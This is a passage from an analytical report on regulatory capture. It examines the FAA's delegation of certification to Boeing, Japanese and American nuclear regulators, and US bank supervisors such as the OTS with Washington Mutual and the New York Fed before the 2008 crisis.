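The manual is the clearest case of missing information affecting an FAA decision, because the official was judging a weaker system than the one Boeing was about to build. For the certification as a whole, the evidence is the international panel's judgement that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal document for working through an unusual design question, and that this would probably have exposed the danger. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

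Delegation was only part of the failure. The FAA still held both safety analyses for months after the redesign, but the panel found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans or some of the supporting documents. An FAA engineer reviewing outdated documents could have missed the problem as a Boeing employee did. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, described it as new, and disclosed the expansion to lower speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information, but found that it was spread among people who did not put it together.

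In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### Managers against engineers

An agency that doesn't understand a system may be short of staff rather than captured by industry. But a lack of knowledge can't explain some other FAA decisions, in which managers overruled specialists who understood the risk.

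One dispute concerned the cable that moves the MAX's rudder, which fragments could cut if an engine broke apart. In 1989, engine fragments had disabled the controls of a DC-10, which crashed in Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA managers proposed to let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, and in January 2017 an expert panel found that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety in the regulations. In all, 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot advised against the proposal, but the FAA certified the aircraft.

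Another dispute was over lightning protection for the 787's composite wings. Boeing stopped fitting copper foil to part of the wing and built about 40 sets without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee about an earlier case. Before the agency certified the 787 in 2011, one of its engineers had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which concluded that no enclosure was necessary. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a container.

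The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture. These disputes support that conclusion better than MCAS does, especially the one over the rudder cable, in which the agency's own experts found that the decision did not meet the regulation. But the committee was looking for failures and examined only Boeing's ODA. It also acknowledged that such disputes are relatively rare and that managers are entitled to overrule their staff. A count of all such disputes, including those in which managers sided against Boeing, would be stronger evidence.

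Many FAA employees shared the committee's worry. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the staff replied, and they did so after the crashes, so the survey may overstate how common this view was.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that enforcement actions by the FAA's certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. In 2015 the FAA had announced that it would respond to more violations with counselling or training and fewer with penalties. The drop could reflect growing leniency or an honest belief that companies report more problems when they don't fear a fine. The FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked.

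### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to a strong safety record. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had a single passenger fatality, while the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year.

A regulator that had stopped caring about safety would be unlikely to have such a good safety record. But better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduce deaths, and most of the airliners then in service had been certified before ODA was fully running. The American figures also exclude the two MAX crashes, because they involved foreign airlines. The record is therefore good evidence that flying in the United States was safe, but much weaker evidence that ODA was a sound way to certify a new design.

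Cost is the more practical argument for delegation. In March 2019 the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That is $180,000 per employee, so the figure is presumably annual. The agency would also have to recruit many of these people from the manufacturers, which could itself weaken its independence.

Elwell's figure is for doing everything in-house, though, and the FAA could keep more of the safety-critical work without going that far, as it did when it reviewed the redesigned MAX in 2020. HSToday reported that the agency itself determined whether the design changes complied with its regulations instead of delegating those findings to Boeing.

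Boeing could still influence the FAA's work when the agency did it itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The assumption about pilot reaction time was one of those that had proved wrong in the original certification.

### Reform, and the return of Boeing's powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in who serves as a representative at the largest manufacturers, required the agency to assign its own advisers to those representatives, and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including information on systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The law also restricts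 the FAA's delegation of critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Certification staff who join manufacturers now face a two-year limit on representing them before the FAA, like the one for airline inspectors.

These changes address what went wrong with MCAS quite directly, but the representatives remain on Boeing's payroll. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA in a way that made retaliation less likely. The panel still saw opportunities for retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and the order in which staff would be furloughed. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

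The FAA's ability to supervise the system also remained in doubt. In 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General said it was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's ODA. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production of the model. A later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

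The FAA took back one of Boeing's delegated powers, the right to issue airworthiness certificates, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit for delivery, and are separate from design approval. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that the agency fully restored this right in July 2026. Since September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing had issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA said that both were reaching similar findings.

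The alternating weeks resemble the timetable that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare federal and state bank supervisors, and are a much better basis for restoring a company's powers than its assurances. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that its own powers depended on them. The comparison would be more informative if the FAA repeated it occasionally now that Boeing has those powers back.

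### The three dates

The two FAA cases give different answers to the question of when independence was lost.

| | Airline inspection (Southwest) | Aircraft certification (Boeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions first shifted | Between 2003 and March 2007 | Probably by 2011 |
| Insiders documented it | 2007 | Between 2011 and 2017 |
| The public learned of it | March 2008 | March 2019 |

The 2011 date for Boeing rests mainly on the decision about the 787's batteries, which Collins recounted eight years later, when the battery fires were well known. The documentary evidence built up gradually. In November 2011 the inspector general reported that some FAA offices weren't dealing effectively with poorly performing ODA staff. By February 2017 unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors were warning that its Boeing office was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs" and devoted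 few resources to oversight. That was a month before the FAA certified the MAX and about two years before most of the public heard of the problem.

The number of years also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2009, when ODA was fully running, FAA decisions shifted within about two years and the public found out after ten. Counting from 1996, when Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation, the intervals are about 15 and 23 years, and from the agency's creation they are 53 and 61. The shortest count is probably the most useful for a new body that delegates heavily from the beginning. Using the longer counts means assuming that the FAA was independent of the industry at the starting date, which is doubtful because the agency had a duty to promote aviation for its first 38 years.

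## Did nuclear regulators lose their independence, and did rebuilding them restore it?

In the United States and Japan, the same part of government at first both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, as the FAA originally did for aviation. The United States separated the two jobs in 1975 and Japan in 2012, so their histories give some evidence on whether separation makes a regulator independent, and for how long.

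### Japan's safety agency and its parent ministry

Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in January 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. An organisation chart from NISA's successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), places NISA under METI's energy agency. The officials who licensed reactors therefore had the same superiors as those who promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check NISA's work.

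METI rotated its own officials through NISA. One of them, Katayama, was running NISA's planning division when the Fukushima accident began. In a press conference transcribed in NRA's *原子力規制庁長官就任会見* (2022), Katayama recalled having no experience of nuclear regulation before that posting and not properly understanding the basic principles for protecting residents from radiation.

METI officials also took jobs in the industry after retiring, a custom known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at power companies over about fifty years. Toru Ishida, who headed the energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in January 2011.

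Two months later, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry, NAIIC, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concluded that a lack of expertise had led to "regulatory capture" and that the regulators' independence was "a mockery".

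According to the report, Japan tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, and NISA told operators to check existing plants against them. The original design of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 assumed a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, and TEPCO now had to assume 600. In 2009 NISA accepted an interim report on Unit 5 that covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important items. The full checks were due that June, but TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew the plant needed reinforcing but allowed the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had added no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3.

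NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA gave no specific instructions and kept no records about this. According to NAIIC, NISA told operators they did not need to plan for a total loss of power because the probability was small, then asked them to write the justification for this. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

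This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because there is evidence of the industry's intent. When regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the power companies lobbied them through their trade federation to slow down. The companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to existing reactors.

However, NAIIC judged NISA after the accident, and some of NISA's delays would have looked less damning without a tsunami. METI also wanted the reactors to keep running, so a lenient decision could have served government policy as much as the companies. When a regulator sits inside a ministry that promotes the industry, it is very hard to distinguish industry capture from political control.

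NISA seems to have had little independence from the start, so it probably didn't become more lenient as it aged, either. The Nuclear Safety Commission had left severe-accident measures to the operators' discretion in 1991, ten years before NISA existed, and the new agency seems to have inherited that relationship with the operators.

### The no-return rule

The Diet abolished NISA, and the NRA opened on September 19, 2012, with strong formal independence. Under the NRA's *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012), the agency belongs to the environment ministry, and a chairman and four commissioners serve five-year terms and exercise its powers independently. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint them or to dismiss one for misconduct or incapacity.

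The "no-return rule" was meant to make staff loyal to the NRA rather than to the ministry they came from, because an official who expects to go back to METI has a reason not to annoy it. NAIIC wanted the rule applied without exception. The government first planned to apply it to only seven senior officials out of 485 staff, according to Sekine's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*. The law that passed covered the whole staff but allowed exceptions in special circumstances for the first five years.

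The rule is also narrower than its name suggests. *原子力規制庁の組織文化の目指したもの*, an essay on the agency's culture by Masaya Yasui, a former METI official who headed the NRA's secretariat from 2017 to 2019, describes it as stopping staff from returning to the parts of other ministries that promote nuclear power. On that description, someone from METI could go back to a METI office that deals with another subject, such as trade. Yasui thinks the rule is right but says it severely constrains recruitment and that some officials overreact to it. Some officials in the environment ministry, which doesn't promote nuclear power, worried that working at the NRA for a time would limit their careers at the ministry.

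The rule restricts where staff go next, but not where they come from. The first head of the secretariat was a former Tokyo police chief, the second came from the environment ministry, and the third, Yasui, came from METI. Another police official followed, then Katayama in July 2022. A reporter pointed out that former METI officials now held all three of the secretariat's top posts. Katayama replied that this was a coincidence of seniority, asked to be judged by future actions, and mentioned no longer going to reunions with METI colleagues who had joined in the same year.

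That answer shows that the rule has some effect on behaviour. Officials who can't return to METI's nuclear offices have less to gain by pleasing them. But they still know the people there and may share their outlook, which is the kind of influence Kwak calls cultural capture.

Different rules apply to the commissioners. The law excludes anyone currently employed by a nuclear operator, and in July 2012 the government added a guideline excluding people who had worked for one in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. In 2014, after a change of government, the new cabinet appointed Satoru Tanaka, a professor who had recently been a director of the nuclear industry's main association, and said it was not applying its predecessor's guideline.

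The first two chairmen, Shunichi Tanaka and Toyoshi Fuketa, had spent much of their careers at state nuclear research institutes. The third, Shinsuke Yamanaka, came from Osaka University, joined the NRA as a commissioner in 2017 and became chairman in 2022. Fuketa now heads decommissioning at a state body that supports the Fukushima clean-up, according to NRC's *Toyoshi Fuketa*. That body also holds a controlling stake in TEPCO. The NRA's public log of meetings with regulated companies and organisations covered by the no-return rule, *被規制者及びノーリターンルール対象組織との面談について（委員）* (2026), records that Fuketa attended one in February 2026 with a dozen people from TEPCO. The log at least lets outsiders see such contacts, which they never could under NISA.

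### Borrowing staff from the industry

The NRA also takes staff on loan from the companies it regulates. Their number has risen considerably since 2012, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. CNIC's list, reproduced in the campaigner Kanna Mitsuta's presentation *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation", 2026), has 41 posts filled from power companies, reactor makers and contractors, or about 4% of the NRA's 1,064 staff. Most are in research, training or other support work, but several are in the divisions that review reactors.

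These employees may not handle work related to their own company or hold a post with licensing authority over it. Yet the list includes an employee of a Chubu Electric subsidiary posted to the NRA's office at Hamaoka, a plant that Chubu Electric owns. The person's duties there may be harmless, but the posting seems inconsistent with the purpose of the restriction.

Yasui's essay makes the best case for hiring from industry. The United States and France can recruit regulators who learned about reactors in their navies. Japan has no nuclear navy, so nearly everyone with experience running a commercial-scale plant has worked for a company. By March 2021, more than a quarter of the NRA's staff were mid-career recruits, many of them from the private sector. NAIIC had blamed capture on a lack of expertise, and the NRA could hardly remedy that without hiring people who knew the industry from inside.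 Permanent recruits have at least left their old employers, whereas employees on loan expect to go back. The no-return rule removes that expectation for officials from METI's nuclear offices, but no comparable rule covers TEPCO employees.

### Has the NRA stayed strict?

In January 2013, soon after the NRA was set up, a senior official at the agency gave Japan Atomic Power a draft report on geological faults beneath its Tsuruga plant, about a week before publication. The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013) reported that the NRA removed the official.

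Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has often made tough decisions. By July 2022 it had approved 17 of 27 applications to meet its new safety standards, and one of the rest had been waiting for nearly nine years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, a decision its predecessor, NISA, would probably not have made.

The deadline for antiterrorism facilities shows how the NRA treated one rule at different times. In 2015 it gave operators extra time by delaying the start of the five-year limit until it approved a plant's construction plan. In 2019 it refused to extend the limit again, and the next year Kyushu Electric had to shut two reactors at its Sendai plant for missing it. But in April 2026 the NRA approved a plan to count the five years from the start of a reactor's operation, as Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on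 N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026) reported. This would help operators about to miss the deadline. The NRA has become more lenient on this rule since 2019, though it made its first concession only three years after it opened.

The NRA's most disputed decision concerned how long reactors could operate. After Fukushima, the Diet wrote a 40-year limit into the reactor safety law, with extensions to 60 years meant to be exceptional. The industry wanted to exclude the years that reactors had spent shut down. In July 2020 the NRA adopted a statement that the length of operation was not for the regulator to decide, which allowed METI to take over the question.

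Hajime Matsukubo, of the campaign group that counted the borrowed staff, reconstructed what happened next in *原子力規制庁・資源エネルギー庁の運転期間延長事前検討問題* (2023). From July 28, 2022, the NRA's staff held repeated meetings and calls with METI about extending reactor lives. On August 24, the prime minister publicly asked for a study of longer operation. The commissioners didn't take up the subject until September 28, and they broadly accepted the staff's approach on November 2. After the campaign group published leaked internal documents on December 21, the NRA's secretariat admitted that the talks had taken place. Its staff had thrown away METI's papers, and in January they collected another set from a METI official at a Tokyo subway station.

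In February 2023 the commissioners approved the change by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against it, argued that no new scientific finding justified it. The Diet then moved the 60-year limit on reactor operation into an electricity law under METI and allowed reactors to run longer by not counting some periods of shutdown.

In the NRA's defense, it still checks old reactors for deterioration, and must now do so at least every ten years once a reactor has run for thirty. A country may also reasonably decide that a fixed age limit is energy policy. But the commissioners should have known that their staff were already working on the change with the ministry that wanted it. The main pressure came from the government, so this looks more like political control than capture, even though the industry had asked for something similar. It happened a decade after the no-return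 rule took effect, and nobody had to break that rule.

Mitsuta sees a general decline and also cites the Hamaoka plant, where Chubu Electric had manipulated the data behind its estimate of the strongest earthquake the plant should withstand. The NRA judged the estimate broadly reasonable in September 2023, learned of the fraud from a tip in February 2025, and halted its review in January 2026. Being deceived doesn't make a regulator captured, and the NRA acted firmly once the fraud was public. But it declined to make a general check of other plants, although firms involved in Hamaoka's geological surveys had worked at most of them.

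Fuketa was worried about the NRA's future when he stepped down as chairman in September 2022. He said at his last press conference that the agency had so far resisted capture but would need to maintain "constructive tension" with those it regulated, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

### The American split and Davis-Besse

The US Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power since 1954. Congress abolished it in 1974. Its regulatory work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy. Five commissioners run the NRC, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

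The split did not end doubts about the regulator's independence. In 1987 a House subcommittee report accused the NRC of "coziness" with the industry. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who controlled the NRC's budget in the Senate, threatened deep cuts unless it regulated less heavily, and the agency soon adopted a new inspection system. The 1998 episode fits Weingast's view that legislators steer agencies.

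The best-documented case is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the deadline, but the agency never issued it and instead let the plant run until February 16, almost exactly halfway between the two dates.

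When the plant shut down, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let FirstEnergy's plant run until February 2002 largely to spare the company the cost of an earlier shutdown. The inspector general also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when the law required it to have reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism, saying that the staff had judged the plant safe to run until February based on the technical information they had, and that cost had not overridden safety.

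The staff did not know about the hole, and FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. The size of the hole is therefore weak evidence of the agency's motives. The draft order is stronger evidence, because it shows that staff considered the known risk of cracking serious enough to close the plant. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office also found that the NRC had documented its reasoning poorly and relied on a flawed estimate of the risk.

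The decision was lenient, and the inspector general's account of the motive is plausible, but one decision does not amount to a lasting shift. The NRC then kept Davis-Besse closed until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest penalty at the time. Either the agency had not been captured or the scandal had made it stricter again.

### The NRC since 2024

The NRC has changed more since 2024 than in the twenty years after Davis-Besse, and mostly through the actions of elected politicians.

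In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities. It required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The industry had lobbied for the law and certainly influenced it, but Congress acted openly and could believe in good faith that slow licensing was keeping clean electricity off the grid. The law also complicates later attempts to measure capture, because Carpenter's benchmark is statutory intent, which Congress changed.

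In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordered a complete revision of the NRC's rules. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. Both were acts of political control, whether or not the industry supported them.

The president's choice of a replacement raises both concerns. Nuclear News' *Nieh sworn in to NRC* (2025) reported that Ho Nieh took Hanson's seat in December 2025. Nieh had worked at the NRC for more than twenty years and then became vice president of regulatory affairs at Southern Nuclear, a reactor operator, according to the NRC's *Chairman Ho Nieh*. The president made him chairman in January 2026. Nieh went through the revolving door between regulator and industry in both directions, but his appointment also gave the agency a chairman who had once been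 one of its resident inspectors.

The NRC has also agreed to fast-track reactors that the Department of Energy has already vetted. Nuclear Engineering International's *Ho Nieh appointed NRC chairman* reported complaints from some former regulators that this would reduce the NRC to rubber-stamping the department's policy. The department inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, so if the NRC comes to rely on the department's reviews, that would undo part of the 1974 split without a new law.

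On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Court did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC's commissioners had the same legal protection, and their agency also issues binding rules and penalises companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of such commissions at will. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, citing the Fed's distinct history.

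Congress could still make it harder for a president to dominate a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules or a requirement that commissioners from both parties vote for a decision, though either could stop an agency from acting.

Japan's commissioners now have much stronger formal protection than America's. Yet four of the five accepted the government's plan on reactor ages, which fits Maggetti's finding that formal independence does not guarantee independence in practice. American commissioners will have to consider the risk of dismissal before every decision the president might dislike, including those that would help the industry. A later president could use the power of dismissal to make the NRC stricter.

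### When was independence lost?

| | NISA | Japan's NRA | NRC, Davis-Besse | NRC, presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions first shifted | By its creation in 2001 | 2022, on reactor ages | November 2001 | 2025 at the earliest |
| Insiders documented it | Unclear, partly because NISA kept poor records | December 2022 | December 2002 | June 2025, when Hanson objected to the dismissal |
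| The public learned of it | 2011 to 2012 | December 2022 | March 2002 to January 2003 | May and June 2025 |

NISA's first shift came at its creation, the NRA's after ten years and the NRC's after almost 27. If the House subcommittee was right in 1987, the NRC's came after 12 years at most. The dates for presidential control show only when the president gained control of the NRC. Finding out how far its judgements have changed will require comparing its licensing decisions before and after 2025.

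The NRA lost its independence to the government after ten years. If only capture by industry counts, the agency is a censored case, with no capture observed in 14 years but some warning signs. Because of the leak, the public learned of the loss almost as soon as insiders did, whereas at the FAA's Boeing office the public learned at least two years after insiders.

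## Did bank supervisors grow too close to banks before the 2008 crisis, and how quickly?

Before 2008, American lenders could change their supervisor by changing their type of licence, whereas an aircraft manufacturer or a power company has to deal with whichever safety regulator its country provides. Many lenders that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis had passed their examinations until a few months earlier, and official inquiries tried to find out why. The evidence covers three supervisors of very different ages. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York opened in 1914, Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, and the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) gained its full powers in 2001.

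### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Thrifts are savings institutions that hold most of their assets in mortgages. The OTS, part of the Treasury, was funded by fees from thrifts. Its mission included encouraging "a competitive industry", so, like the early FAA, it had a duty to the industry as well as to the public.

The OTS supervised lenders with thrift charters, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised those with national bank charters. A lender that switched charters paid its fees to the new supervisor. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15% of the OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008. If the agency had lost that money and cut its staff in proportion, it would have lost about 120 to 155 of its roughly 1,030 employees. In March 2007 Countrywide,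 a lender with about $200 billion in assets at its height, moved from the comptroller to the OTS. The subcommittee did not establish why, but the move showed that even the largest lenders could change supervisor.

Washington Mutual (WaMu) decided in 2005 to move from fixed-rate mortgages toward riskier loans. It expected subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, to earn more than seven times the margin of fixed-rate ones. It also sold "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. It did not verify the borrower's income on 73% of these.

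OTS examiners noticed the problems. They sorted their findings into observations, recommendations and criticisms, with criticisms being the most serious. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) gives the totals.

| Examination | Hours spent | Findings | Criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 25 |
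| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 11 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 11 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 3 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 1 |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 16 |

Between 2003 and 2007, examiners increased the time they spent on Washington Mutual (WaMu) by 77% but made far fewer serious criticisms, even as its lending got riskier. The inspectors general found that WaMu had left many of the problems uncorrected, which suggests that improvement at the bank doesn't explain the drop in criticisms. In May 2006 WaMu persuaded the Office of Thrift Supervision to reduce a criticism of the bank's lending standards to a recommendation. A WaMu employee told executives that a colleague had got the agency "to see the light".

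From 2001 until February 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) gave Washington Mutual a rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, meaning "fundamentally sound". It downgraded the bank to 4 a week before closing it on September 25, 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

John Reich, director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), called Washington Mutual (WaMu) "my largest constituent" in a May 2007 email. The OTS also relied on WaMu's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems examiners found. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the OTS did this with no other thrift.

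In October 2006 the federal banking agencies jointly told lenders to check that borrowers could still afford their loans once low introductory rates ended. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had argued for weaker standards, partly using data from Washington Mutual (WaMu). WaMu calculated that complying would cut its lending on option mortgages by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until someone forced the bank to act. The OTS told WaMu that the guidance was flexible. Other agencies expected immediate compliance, but the OTS gave its thrifts over a year to comply, according to a 2010 memo by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

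The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) considered WaMu riskier than the OTS rating implied. In 2007 it asked to inspect loan files to see whether WaMu was following the guidance, and the OTS refused. The FDIC had its own enforcement powers, but a senior official told the subcommittee that other regulators would have seen its use of them as "an act of war".

The OTS was just as patient with IndyMac, a Californian lender that became a thrift in 2000. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) found that the OTS had up to 40 examiners working on IndyMac but took no enforcement action until June 2008. IndyMac failed the next month, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac* that in May 2008 Darrel Dochow, the OTS's western regional director, had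 let IndyMac alter its accounts, which delayed disclosure of its losses. When an OTS policy official objected in May 2007 that loans made without checking income or assets were unsafe, Dochow also warned the lead examiner at WaMu not to pass this on as the agency's view.

### Fees, or a shared mistake?

Staff shortages explain little of this. Although the OTS had hired nobody for several years before 2005, its examiners found 545 problems at WaMu in six years, and the agency was unwilling to act on them.

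A mistaken theory of risk, shared by the industry and its regulators, explains much more. The FDIC accepted the OTS's rating of WaMu until 2008 because the bank was profitable and its borrowers were still paying. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office told Congress that regulators had seen weak risk controls at several large financial companies but held back because the companies looked strong and had promised improvements. Reich testified in *Statement of John M. Reich* (2010) that his greatest regret was failing to stop loans without proof of income. He had been swayed by the argument that West Coast lenders had made them for over twenty years with few losses. WaMu also hid from the OTS that its own investigators had found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one office in 2005.

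But a shared mistake can't explain why the OTS was more lenient than other agencies that saw the same market, or why it kept the FDIC away from the loan files. Two former WaMu risk officers who had also worked at banks under the comptroller found the OTS gentler than the comptroller. Reich argued against involving a second agency because it confuses a bank about who is in charge and can alarm depositors. But the FDIC already had an examiner stationed at WaMu, and letting that examiner read some loan files was unlikely to cause a panic.

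The evidence about fees is circumstantial. Reich denied ever feeling a need to protect the agency's revenue and called the suggestion an insult to examiners. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said only that fees and the fear of a charter switch might have influenced the OTS. A supervisor also loses a bank's fees if the bank fails, so fees encourage leniency only while the supervisor thinks the bank is more likely to leave than to collapse. The OTS probably thought so in 2006, when WaMu was making money, and its mistake about the risk would have strengthened the incentive to be lenient. A later section, on who pays the overseer, covers the statistical work on supervisors' fees.

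There is little sign that politicians instructed the OTS. In March 2008 an OTS official asked for a position paper on why the Treasury, the agency's parent department, should stay out of WaMu's supervision. The OTS was thus defending its independence from politicians while deferring to a bank, which fits the trade-off Maggetti suggested.

By 2006, the OTS could reasonably be described as captured. For years it was lenient with several lenders and allowed more than other agencies did, and WaMu deliberately encouraged this. Whether the fees caused the leniency is much less certain.

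### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed did not depend on fees from the banks it supervised, yet some of its own staff thought it had been too deferential to them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong before the crisis. Beim's confidential report said a number of people believed supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) describes a culture in which managers diluted findings through layers of vetting and a search for consensus, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors.

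One supervisor told Beim of seeing capture set in "within three weeks on the job", according to Credit Union Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). This describes how fast a person noticed or absorbed the habits of the New York Fed, which was already more than ninety years old, so it doesn't show how quickly the institution itself was captured. If three weeks is typical, replacing individual examiners would do little good, because the newcomers would soon behave like everyone else.

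Some of Beim's interviewees instead blamed a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the staff who managed relations with banks. These staff resemble the self-doubting officials in Leaver's model. Training would help them, but it would do much less for an examiner who had adopted the bank's point of view. Beim collected these opinions after the crisis and did not count how often supervisors had given way to banks.

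After the crisis the New York Fed hired a wave of expert examiners, including Carmen Segarra, who worked inside Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reports that she secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio. Segarra had concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. On one recording her boss presses her to change that conclusion, asking, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Segarra offered to go through the evidence with senior staff and to accept being overruled once she had submitted the finding, but ProPublica reports that this was not enough.

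The New York Fed later dismissed Segarra. It said the decision was "based entirely on performance grounds" and defended its record as a supervisor. Her boss may also have honestly believed that what Goldman had in place qualified as a policy. Managers may overrule an examiner, as they did at the FAA, but if they press the examiner to withdraw a finding instead, the disagreement never enters the record, which makes leniency harder to measure later.

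The recordings suggest that some of the habits Beim described had survived the crisis and his report. But they come from one examiner on one team, so they can't show how common such pressure was. They also don't show that anyone at the New York Fed was trying to benefit Goldman or hoping for a job there. Kwak's idea of cultural capture and ordinary bureaucratic caution fit the recordings better than either of those motives.

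### Northern Rock and the light touch

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had grown by borrowing short-term from other banks instead of relying on deposits. It lost that funding in August 2007. The Bank of England had to rescue it in September, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised it in February 2008.

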